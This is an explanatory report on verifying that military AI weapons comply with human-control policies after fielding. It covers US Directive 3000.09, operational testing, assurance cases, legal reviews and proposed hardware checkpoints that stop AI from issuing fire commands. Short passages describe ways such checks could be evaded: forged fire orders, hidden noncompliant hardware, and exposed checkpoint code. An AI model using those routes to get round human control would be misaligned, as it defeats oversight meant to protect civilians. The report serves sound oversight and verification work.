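# Verifying compliance with military AI policies after deployment

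## What has to be checked, and why learned systems are hard to inspect

Armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted policies to govern it. These policies usually require that a person exercise judgement over the use of force, that engineers test a system before troops receive it, and that someone monitor its behaviour afterwards. Verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is meeting such obligations. It gets harder once a weapon is fielded, meaning that forces hold it and can use it in operations, because its owner can replace the software overnight and has military reasons to keep outsiders from inspecting it.

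Suppose two armed drones have the same airframe, camera, radio, processor and warhead. One finds a vehicle, sends the picture to an operator and waits for a command to fire. The other finds the vehicle and attacks without waiting for a command. They differ only in software, possibly in a single setting, so an observer on the ground would see no difference between them. Real weapons can differ in this way, as Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*.

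The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, comes close to being both at once. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, it can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The same ambiguity led to a dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that the drone had hunted down retreating soldiers, and some analysts concluded that it had acted without an operator. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but, Kallenborn notes, acknowledged that Turkish drones could use the technology. Knowing the drone's capabilities could not settle what it had done on that occasion.

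### What a trained model is

If programmers had written all of a drone's behaviour as instructions, inspecting the code would be a long but ordinary task, and a competent inspector with access could find and read a line that blocks the weapon until an operator sends consent. In a learned system, at least part of the behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and that part has no such lines.

A model that recognises vehicles is a very long calculation. The camera image enters as a list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of each point. The model multiplies them by other numbers, its weights w, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple function and passes the results to a further layer, which does the same again. At the end comes a score, say 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". In short form, score = f(x; w). Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training usually begins with random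 ones. The training program feeds in a picture that a person has labelled, measures the error L between the model's score and the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many repetitions, the scores are mostly right.

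A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, often millions or billions of them. No single weight stands for "tank" or "ambulance". Almost every weight affects the score of almost every picture, so the rule the model follows exists only in their combined effect. An inspector could have the complete file, repeat every multiplication, and still not know how the model would score an untested picture. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study of how to check compliance with arms control on AI, attributes the difficulty to machine learning itself, which optimises for software that works, whether or not people can follow it.

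Most weapons mix the two kinds of software. Ordinary code can check for operator consent while learned weights recognise targets. Reading the code might then establish that the drone waits for a command, but not that it correctly labels vehicles in the picture it sends. An operator who approves an attack on a mislabelled bus has given consent without exercising much judgement. Most rules intend human control to mean an informed decision by a responsible person, and in a learned system part of the information comes from the model.

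The model also changes after deployment. Developers retrain it on new data, which produces a file of the same size with different numbers in it, and they update the software around it. Some systems can keep adjusting their own weights as they operate, so two drones that were identical when they left the factory gradually come to behave differently. Behaviour can change even when the file does not. A model trained on pictures of desert in summer may do badly in snow because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use.

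Forbidding changes to deployed systems would not be sensible. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that select their own targets. It requires tests to show, before a system is approved for fielding, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. This is good safety practice, but it also means that a weapon in use may differ greatly from the version an inspector passed a month earlier.

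### Four kinds of rule

What an inspector must check depends on which of four things a military AI rule requires: a property of the system, a way of using it, a process that its owner must carry out, or abstention from a certain action.

Directive 3000.09 first requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is a property of the weapon, so in principle an inspector could check it by examining one example and then showing that all the others are the same. But the inspector has no fixed standard to check against, because the directive leaves "appropriate" open. Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with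 the situation. Allies also use different wording. Britain's is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of coalition policies in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website.

Other properties in the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. A tester can mark a boundary on a range and observe what the weapon does when it gets there. The directive also calls for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Code written by a programmer can satisfy that requirement, but it is doubtful that a large trained model can if the requirement is read strictly. The department presumably reads it with some latitude.

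The directive's definitions further complicate verification because they define autonomous weapons by capability but semi-autonomous weapons by intended use, which inspectors cannot determine from the hardware. An autonomous weapon is one that *can*, once activated, choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone such as the Altius arguably meets both definitions, and its classification determines whether it needs approval from the department's most senior officials.

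Rules about use bind the people who command and operate the weapon. The directive requires the combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, to use these weapons consistently with their "design, testing, certification, operator training" and approval. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories without new approval. Checking compliance requires evidence from each use about what the system sensed, what the operator saw, and who gave which commands and when, because examining the weapon in a hangar cannot show whether people followed these rules.

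The largest group of rules prescribes a process. Under the directive, the armed service that owns a weapon must test changes made after the first round of operational testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. It must also monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests. The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles of February 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), which the directive reprints, mostly prescribe a process too. The reliability principle commits the Pentagon to testing and assuring AI systems within defined uses "across their entire life cycles". The governability principle is instead a property rule, because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense added six tenets for carrying out the principles.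 The tenet on warfighter trust calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence, and user feedback.

A process rule also appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. Under it, states should make sure, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that teach themselves or receive continuous updates. Process rules are the easiest to check, because a process produces records that can be audited (examined, along with actual practice, against a stated rule). They are also the weakest evidence of how a weapon will behave, which is what people outside the armed forces care about most. An audit can establish that a test took place and met its standard, but how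 much this shows about the weapon's behaviour depends on how good the test was.

Bans are rarer than public debate suggests. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires a senior review of most new ones, once before formal development and again before fielding. Several groups are exempt, among them supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that phrase nowhere in the department's policy when the 2012 version was in force, and the 2023 text does not contain it either.

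The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act contains a clearer ban. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not cover AI that helps to choose nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill proposed to ban. To verify compliance with the committee's version, an inspector would have to establish where a decision begins and show that AI plays no part in it. Software that sorts the warnings on which a president acts might or might not count as part of the decision.

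The same draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into features that an inspector could look for. Weapons would need to have a way for an operator to supervise them and to intervene or stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Specifying these features would improve the prospects for verification more than a better instrument would.

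### Which of these texts apply in December 2026

The text of Directive 3000.09 quoted above took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the Pentagon may already have replaced the 2023 text. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews may help the rule keep up with the technology, but they also complicate inspection, because a weapon approved under one version of the directive may be in service under a later one.

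The ethical principles and the tenets still stand. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy as the means of putting the principles into practice. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 shifted the emphasis, putting speed first and specifying that Responsible AI means using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

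The Political Declaration is a statement of intent with no legal force, and states that endorse it accept no inspection. The Senate's nuclear ban was a committee draft when the panel finished work on it in June, and the Arms Control Association called its path through Congress uncertain. The parallel House draft was less detailed and mainly instructed the Pentagon to update its directive. Of the four kinds of rule, the ban therefore has the weakest standing. The process rules are backed by several texts, although they reveal the least about behaviour.

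### Who inspects, and what each may see

Here, "inspector" means anyone who checks compliance. Inspectors differ greatly in what they can see, and military testers see the most. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the operational test plans of major weapons programmes and sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. Government lawyers carry out the weapons review, which examines whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully. These testers and lawyers all work for the department whose compliance is in question, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

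Legislators and their auditors can demand documents and question officials, but they do not usually operate the weapon themselves. Congress has legislated on notice of those waivers, in a provision that AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as enacted (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The GAO review examined a selection of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026.

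A company that trained a model holds the weights and the training data, and probably understands the model better than any official does, but it may know very little about how forces use it. The White House memorandum also limits what a company could do about a breach. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A military has understandable reasons to insist on this, but it removes the supplier's strongest means of enforcing any condition it attached to the sale.

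States have yet to agree on a treaty for autonomous weapons, and inspectors from a treaty body would see only what the treaty allowed. Mittelsteadt expects secrecy to be a severe obstacle, because states guard their algorithms for fear of losing an advantage and have reason not even to disclose which systems contain AI. A rival state without inspection rights has to rely on its own sensors, intercepted communications and the wreckage of drones it has shot down. Kallenborn thinks flight logs, images and components from wreckage could be useful evidence, though military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

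The public has the least information. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as disclosing little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. One of the few public facts is a spokesperson's statement in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was building no autonomous weapons or whether the ones it built fell under the exemptions.

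### Two meanings of "verification", and a missile that inspectors could measure

In engineering, verifying software means showing that it meets its specification, and Directive 3000.09 uses the word in this sense when it calls for "verification and validation". In arms control, verification means checking whether a party is keeping its obligations. The second of the two drones, which fires without a human command, could pass engineering verification if its specification called for that, but it would still breach a rule that required one. Engineering evidence can support a judgement about compliance, but somebody must also confirm that the specification matches the rule and that the tested software is the same software used in the field.

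Arms controllers have never required verification to provide certainty. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. This standard is harder to meet for software than for missiles, because missiles take years to build and deploy, while an update can reach a whole fleet in hours.

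Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, and inspectors could use physical measurements to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the problem of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it permitted. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Since nuclear warheads emit neutrons, the two missiles produced different neutron readings, and experts built a detector that told them apart with little disruption to the forces that held them.

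The method worked because the reading came from the feature that distinguished the banned missile. No one could alter the reading overnight and restore it the next morning, and physicists on both sides could agree on what it meant. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers do examine a model's internal workings to find out what it has learned, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet supply evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

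Physical evidence can still help in checking learned systems. Kallenborn argues that a recovered drone with no means of receiving commands very probably acted autonomously, and that one without a specialised AI chip very probably could not have. The two drones from the same production line have both a radio and a chip, so neither test can distinguish them. Mittelsteadt suggests measuring the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run code. This might reveal that software has changed since an inspection, but someone would first have to establish that the software was compliant when inspected.

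The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of nuclear verification, because the INF Treaty limited which missiles a state could possess, and possession is about the easiest thing to verify. A neutron detector could not have shown whether a crew had followed its rules of engagement. Some of the difficulty with military AI therefore comes from the rules, which concern conduct and judgement, and would remain even if inspectors could fully understand every model.

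Some specialists would check compliance by testing systems before fielding and again after each change. Others would inspect the hardware and record which software it runs, require proof after each attack that a human was in control, or monitor systems while they are in use. A fifth group expects verification to fall short and would base the rules on something other than verification. They disagree mainly over whether tests predict behaviour in the field, whether examiners can find a forbidden behaviour inside a trained model, whether records show what a system did and what a person decided, and whether inspectors will get the access, staff and time they need.

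## The case for testing before fielding and again after each change

Many defence test organisations and military lawyers hold that weapons should be checked before anyone uses them, because testers have the most access then. A government tester can obtain the weights and training data, question the engineers, and put a drone through situations its makers would rather avoid, such as a lost radio link or a school bus parked beside a tank. An inspector who arrives after an attack can study only that event and whatever data survived it. The owner's secrecy does not obstruct testers who have security clearances, and a fault they find on a test range adds delay and expense but kills no one. When the software changes, the same people can test it again. Other verification methods also depend on this testing. For example, a record that a drone was running version 7 of its software is of little use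 unless someone has tested how version 7 behaves.

The United States has published an unusually full account of its testing and approval process. Government teams run developmental tests while engineers are still building the system. Ordinary troops then use it in realistic conditions during operational testing. Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials unless they belong to an exempt group.

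### Developmental testing

Developmental testing shows whether a system meets its technical requirements and exposes faults while they are still easy to correct. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change a model's output, and the model has too many parameters for testers to explore, so a good result in one test may not hold in the next. Developers also change the configuration so often that results go out of date. The guidebook recommends bringing testers in early, when they can still influence the design and object to untestable requirements. Such an objection may be more useful than any later measurement when a requirement uses a phrase as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

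A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), describes how to build up evidence in steps. Flight software can run first in a simulation, then on a small unmanned aircraft, then on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, and only after that on the aircraft that will carry it into service. The guidebook also reports a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas that is good evidence for early scrutiny. They studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before its flight tests, a team mapped who or what controlled each part of the system and asked how each command could cause harm if it came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory processes had missed, and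 made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of the issues concerned ambiguous handovers between the human and the machine, and any rule about human control depends on those handovers.

This stage should leave a later inspector with records of the test procedures, data, measures and results, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The guidebook also advises programmes to write down, before deployment, what range of behaviour they will accept. That document would be especially useful to an inspector because it fixes the owner's standard before anyone knows how the weapon has performed. But the guidebooks are only advice, so a programme can depart from them.

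They also suggest that engineers can limit retesting by isolating safety-critical code, such as flight control, from the rest of the software. Changes to the critical code then need thorough tests, while changes elsewhere need only limited ones. This works well for code that a programmer wrote, but a model that recognises vehicles is harder to classify. A programme might class it as noncritical because it does not fly the aircraft, yet it determines what the operator sees before approving an attack. An inspector should therefore ask how a programme decided which software was critical, as well as what it tested.

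### Operational testing

Operational testers ask whether troops can carry out their mission with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December, sets the rules for testing AI. Testers must evaluate the usual military qualities, such as effectiveness and survivability, and how well the system meets the department's five ethical principles for AI. They also examine how well users can predict what the system will do and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react, which is the closest the American test regime comes to measuring human judgement.

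The manual's main safeguard is an independent test set that developers never see. Developers use training data to set the weights and validation data to tune the training process. They share another test set with the government so that both sides score the model in the same way. The independent set shares no items with any of these. It must represent real operations and include conditions absent from training, and it should grow over time. A model that has merely been fitted to familiar pictures will do worse on it. An auditor with access could test the version now in service on the same independent set and compare the scores with those on file.

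The choice of score matters. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show armoured vehicles. The model flags 110 pictures as showing armoured vehicles, 90 of them correctly.

- Accuracy, the share of all pictures it labels correctly, is (90 + 880) / 1,000 = 97%.
- Recall, the share of real armoured vehicles it finds, is 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 / 110 = 82%.

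A report that gave only the accuracy would not show that nearly one alarm in five is false. The manual lists all three measures. For a rule about informed human control, precision is probably the most important, since it shows how often a suggestion to the operator is wrong.

The Department of Defense manual gives testers wide access, more than most outside inspectors could expect. Programme managers must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations help write contracts to obtain the developer's models, including the trained weights. Testing also leaves records, including a model card, which sets out a model's uses, limits and test results, and a data card, which explains where a dataset came from and how people labelled it. Test plans must also identify how the models and data have changed between versions.

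After fielding, the programme manager must have a plan that includes the criteria for a new operational test, and a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. The manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat as reasons to measure performance again, but it does not specify how large a change must be. Each programme sets its own threshold, and a manager under pressure to deliver has reasons to set it high. Central testers can resist this in the programmes they oversee.

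The largest gap is in the manual's scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which includes the language models that now draft plans and sort intelligence. The February 2025 guidebook leaves much of its treatment of both to later editions, and the autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action. A language model that recommends targets to an officer could fall outside the main procedures in all three documents.

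### Senior review and the changes that reopen testing

Directive 3000.09 sets two senior reviews for an autonomous weapon, one before development and one before fielding. At the first, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An official account from January 2023, carried by DoD ManTech, described senior review as going beyond the extensive testing and oversight that every weapon receives. The officials judge whether the engineering, testing and legal work is good enough, but they take no measurements of their own. Their decision leaves a record of who accepted the risk and on what evidence, but outsiders do not see that record. In September 2023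 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The directive's triggers for new tests are more exact than the manual's. They are based on operating states, which are modes such as searching, tracking, waiting for consent and attacking. A table called the state transition matrix lists which state can follow which, and under what conditions. Each new or revised state calls for extra tests of the weapon in that state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. In both cases, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, decides what is necessary.

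The triggers in these rules suit the code that programmers wrote better than the parts of the weapon that were learned through training. The two drones differ only in whether they wait for a command to fire. To turn one into the other, an engineer would have to alter the transition from tracking to attacking, which is the kind of change the triggers cover. Retraining the vehicle recogniser leaves the drone's modes and their order unchanged, but the drone may then present a different vehicle to the operator. Only the directive's general rule about critical safety features applies to that change.

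### Tying each claim to its evidence

A large file of test results is hard to use if nobody can tell which result supports which conclusion. Claims-based assurance deals with this by breaking a broad claim about a system into smaller ones, until a test, proof or document can support each one. The resulting structure of claims and evidence is called an assurance case. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy recommends this method and advises developers to include "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

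Suppose the main claim is that a drone will attack only a vehicle that an informed operator has approved. A simple case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | After the developer retrains the tracking model |
|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot fire without the operator's consent | Mathematical proof for 400 lines of isolated code, plus bench tests | Stands, provided nobody has altered that code |
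| It attacks the approved vehicle and not a similar one nearby | 300 trial runs without a switch of target | Lapses until testers repeat the runs |
| Operators notice when the drone has mislabelled a vehicle | Trained operators rejected 57 of 60 pictures that testers had mislabelled on purpose | In doubt if the new model changes what operators see |

The final column shows the main advantage for verification, which is that an update does not require verifying the whole weapon again, and an inspector can see which evidence is no longer valid. The layout also makes it harder for an owner to present a proof about the consent code as though it covered the tracking model.

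The 300 clean runs justify 95% confidence only that the drone switches targets less than once in a hundred attacks. If the true rate of switching were p, the chance of seeing no switch in 300 independent runs would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. The guidebook warns that many of the gravest failures are very rare, so complete testing before deployment is often impossible. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble operations. If all 300 took place in daylight, that might be a defeater for the second claim.

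Assurance cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who compiled the case had begun by assuming the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An assurance case gives little protection unless a sceptical reader examines the evidence in it. The guidebook acknowledges that the overall confidence a case deserves is difficult to quantify.

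### When does an update make a new weapon?

Military lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

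The reviewing lawyer first looks for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, then asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answers depend mostly on the design. But whether forces can direct a learned system at a lawful target depends on how often it confuses soldiers with civilians, and in what conditions, so the lawyer needs the testers' results and enough technical help to understand them. The lawyer's opinion can set specific limits on use that an inspector can later check, such as restricting a drone to open desert. However, Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and most keep them secret.

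Lawyers disagree about which updates require another review. Under a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the duty to review also covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after they have passed a review. On a broad reading, every retrained model is a modified weapon. This reading offers the most protection, but if a force updated its models weekly, its lawyers would either be overwhelmed or start approving updates without reading the paperwork. A narrower reading requires a new review only when the intended use or expected effects change. This is workable, but many updates that matter would escape review. For example, if a developer trains a drone to recognise pickup trucks because insurgents mount guns on them, the drone's range, warhead and official purpose stay the same, but it might mistake far more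 civilians for targets.

A sensible compromise would be to have the first review approve a defined range of targets, places and error rates. Updates that testers show to be within that range would need no new legal opinion, and anything outside it would go back to the lawyers. The legal judgment would then depend on the quality of the retest, which is probably unavoidable. The state would also have to decide which software belongs to the weapon. CSIS argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If lawyers accepted that, an update to a targeting program at headquarters could require a legal review even if no drone or missile had changed.

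Britain is a party to the protocol, and its Ministry of Defence brings these checks together in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part it published in November 2024. The directive covers AI throughout the ministry, including office software, so no one has to decide whether a system is an autonomous weapon before applying it. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and they send the most serious cases to senior officials or ministers. Each major part of the ministry also appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, so an auditor knows whom to question. As in the American system, though, the people who check compliance work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

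### Fewer testers and faster updates

The case for testing holds only if the tests take place and testers can refuse to be hurried. On 28 May 2025 the American Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. In his memorandum, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant work not required by law, and he expected savings of more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own agencies still run the tests, but the central office is independent of the services that buy the weapons, and under Directive 3000.09 it decides which software changes need a full retest. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes.

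The timetable then came under pressure from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued on 9 January. The strategy calls for the latest commercial models to reach the department's users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth called the barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

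The department's strategy treats military AI as a race in which troops with models that are months or years old will face opponents with newer ones. The department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it expects to learn more by giving systems to operators, collecting their comments within days and sending out improvements. Test specialists recommend some of this too. The Department of Defense autonomy guidebook also recommends continuous testing instead of a few large events, and it acknowledges that existing policy does not always support that.

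Critics answer that the strategy lets programmes negotiate away a minimum standard. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programmes, which federal law requires. But the strategy's wording appears to let it waive the operational testing manual, the retest criteria and the senior review under Directive 3000.09, because these are all department policy. The 30-day target also applies to the generative models that the manual excludes. Assembling a hidden test set, running trials with operators and obtaining a legal opinion in that time would be hard, and the next release might arrive before the work was finished. Although the target does not put a new model into a missile within a month, the strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so not all the models it covers will be limited to office work.

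The strategy also removes an outside check by rejecting suppliers' usage restrictions. Contracts for AI services must now permit "any lawful use". When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it in February and March 2026. Whether or not companies should set such limits, removing them makes the government's own tests and reviews more important.

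The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, orders agencies to buy the most advanced AI models faster, but it also requires rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses its assurances about rights as lip service. Yet the memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more demanding than many test plans. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods, including methods for checking that systems conform and for maintaining them in service. Common methods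 would let an auditor compare programmes that now each set their own thresholds. However, the memorandum allows the agencies to classify these methods, so outsiders may never learn what the standard is.

People who know the directive well disagree about how risky it is to rewrite it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who fears that the Pentagon will change policy before thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, is less worried and trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work but a weaker one in documenting for others that a weapon obeys a rule, and a hurried programme is likely to drop that documentation first. The Senate's draft defence act would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully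 autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. If it passes, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive those testing rules.

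## The case for inspecting the hardware and recording the software's identity

A tester needs the model's weights, its training data and months of access, and few states would grant a foreign inspector any of these. Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposal, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is meant for inspectors who get much less. He argues that if a rule reserves the decision to fire for people, an inspector does not have to understand a drone's AI and only has to show that it cannot send a command to the weapon. The inspector can then record exactly which software was on board and check later that it is still there.

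This approach lets inspectors check wiring and a small amount of ordinary code instead of predicting how a model will behave. It works for rules about who or what may give a command, but does little for rules about accuracy or training.

### Zones, checkpoints and the path of a fire command

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors don't need to see all of a weapon's software. Many experts had assumed they would, since any closed part could hide a program that controls the trigger. He treats a drone as a collection of subsystems, for navigation, communication, targeting, firing and so on, and sorts them into two kinds. The owner opens "verification zones" to inspection, including their code and wiring. "Quarantine zones" stay closed and hold the operating system and whatever else the owner wants to keep secret. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so the owner can keep any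 secret in one, provided that it cannot send commands to a protected function.

The surest way to separate two zones is to have no wire between them. Where they have to exchange data, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint at the entrance to the verification zone, a small program that decides which messages may pass and from which senders. All commands go through it, so inspectors can concentrate on one piece of code short enough to read. He accepts that this might slow the weapon down. He also allows for "centaur checkpoints", which let a navigation AI send in target coordinates but not an order to fire.

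His worked example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision. The owner keeps fuel management closed and opens the weapons release, and the inspector traces every input to the release back to its source. With some invented detail, the trace might go like this on a drone that waits for an operator's command:

1. The inspector starts at the release mechanism and finds that only one component, a small controller, can trigger it. The controller is in a verification zone, so the inspector reads its code, which triggers the release when a "fire" message arrives.
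2. Only the checkpoint can send messages to the controller. It accepts "fire" from the radio. From the mission computer, which runs the vehicle recogniser in a quarantine zone, it accepts coordinates and nothing else.
3. The radio passes on a "fire" message only if it carries a signature made with the operator's secret key. The inspector confirms that the drone holds no copy of that key, because the mission computer could use a copy to forge an order.
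4. The ground station holds the key. The inspector checks that the station signs an order only when a person presses a switch, and that no program can imitate the switch.

On the otherwise identical drone that attacks without waiting, the checkpoint also accepts a "fire" command from the mission computer. Because an AI could send that command, the drone fails the inspection, and the inspector doesn't need to examine the model.

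The trace has to continue to the ground station because a drone that acts only on radio commands is still autonomous if a program there issues them. Target coordinates are harder to handle, because if the mission computer can change them after the operator has consented, a model chooses the target even though a person decides when to fire. The checkpoint could tie each consent to one fixed point, but that hardly works against a moving vehicle. Even a clean trace shows only that a person gave the command, not that the person was well informed.

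Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons were not designed this way. Their subsystems are often too entangled to separate, and rebuilding them would take years. He compares the task with carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997 and took until 2023 to implement. The comparison is a little optimistic, since militaries were already abandoning chemical weapons but still want armed drones. Rewiring a fielded drone's chain of command is also the kind of change that requires new operational testing under Directive 3000.09. New designs are more promising, because a weapon whose engineers have isolated its safety-critical code, as the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends, already has much of what a verification zone requires.

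Starting with new weapons would also fit the history of arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had followed weaker ones. But inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A state could likewise present its compliant drones and keep a second set of flight computers in a warehouse. Opening a zone to inspectors also creates a security risk, because an inspector who reads the checkpoint's code learns a good deal about how an enemy might get a false order past it.

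### Looking for AI chips

Some owners will refuse to show any code, so Mittelsteadt suggests physically searching their weapons for AI chips. These chips perform many of a model's multiplications and additions at once, use less precise numbers, and have memory nearby. If the weapons-release subsystem contains no such chip and has no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Inspecting a circuit board reveals few design secrets, so owners might tolerate a search of the whole weapon. Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and would use it as a first pass to decide which weapons need a closer look.

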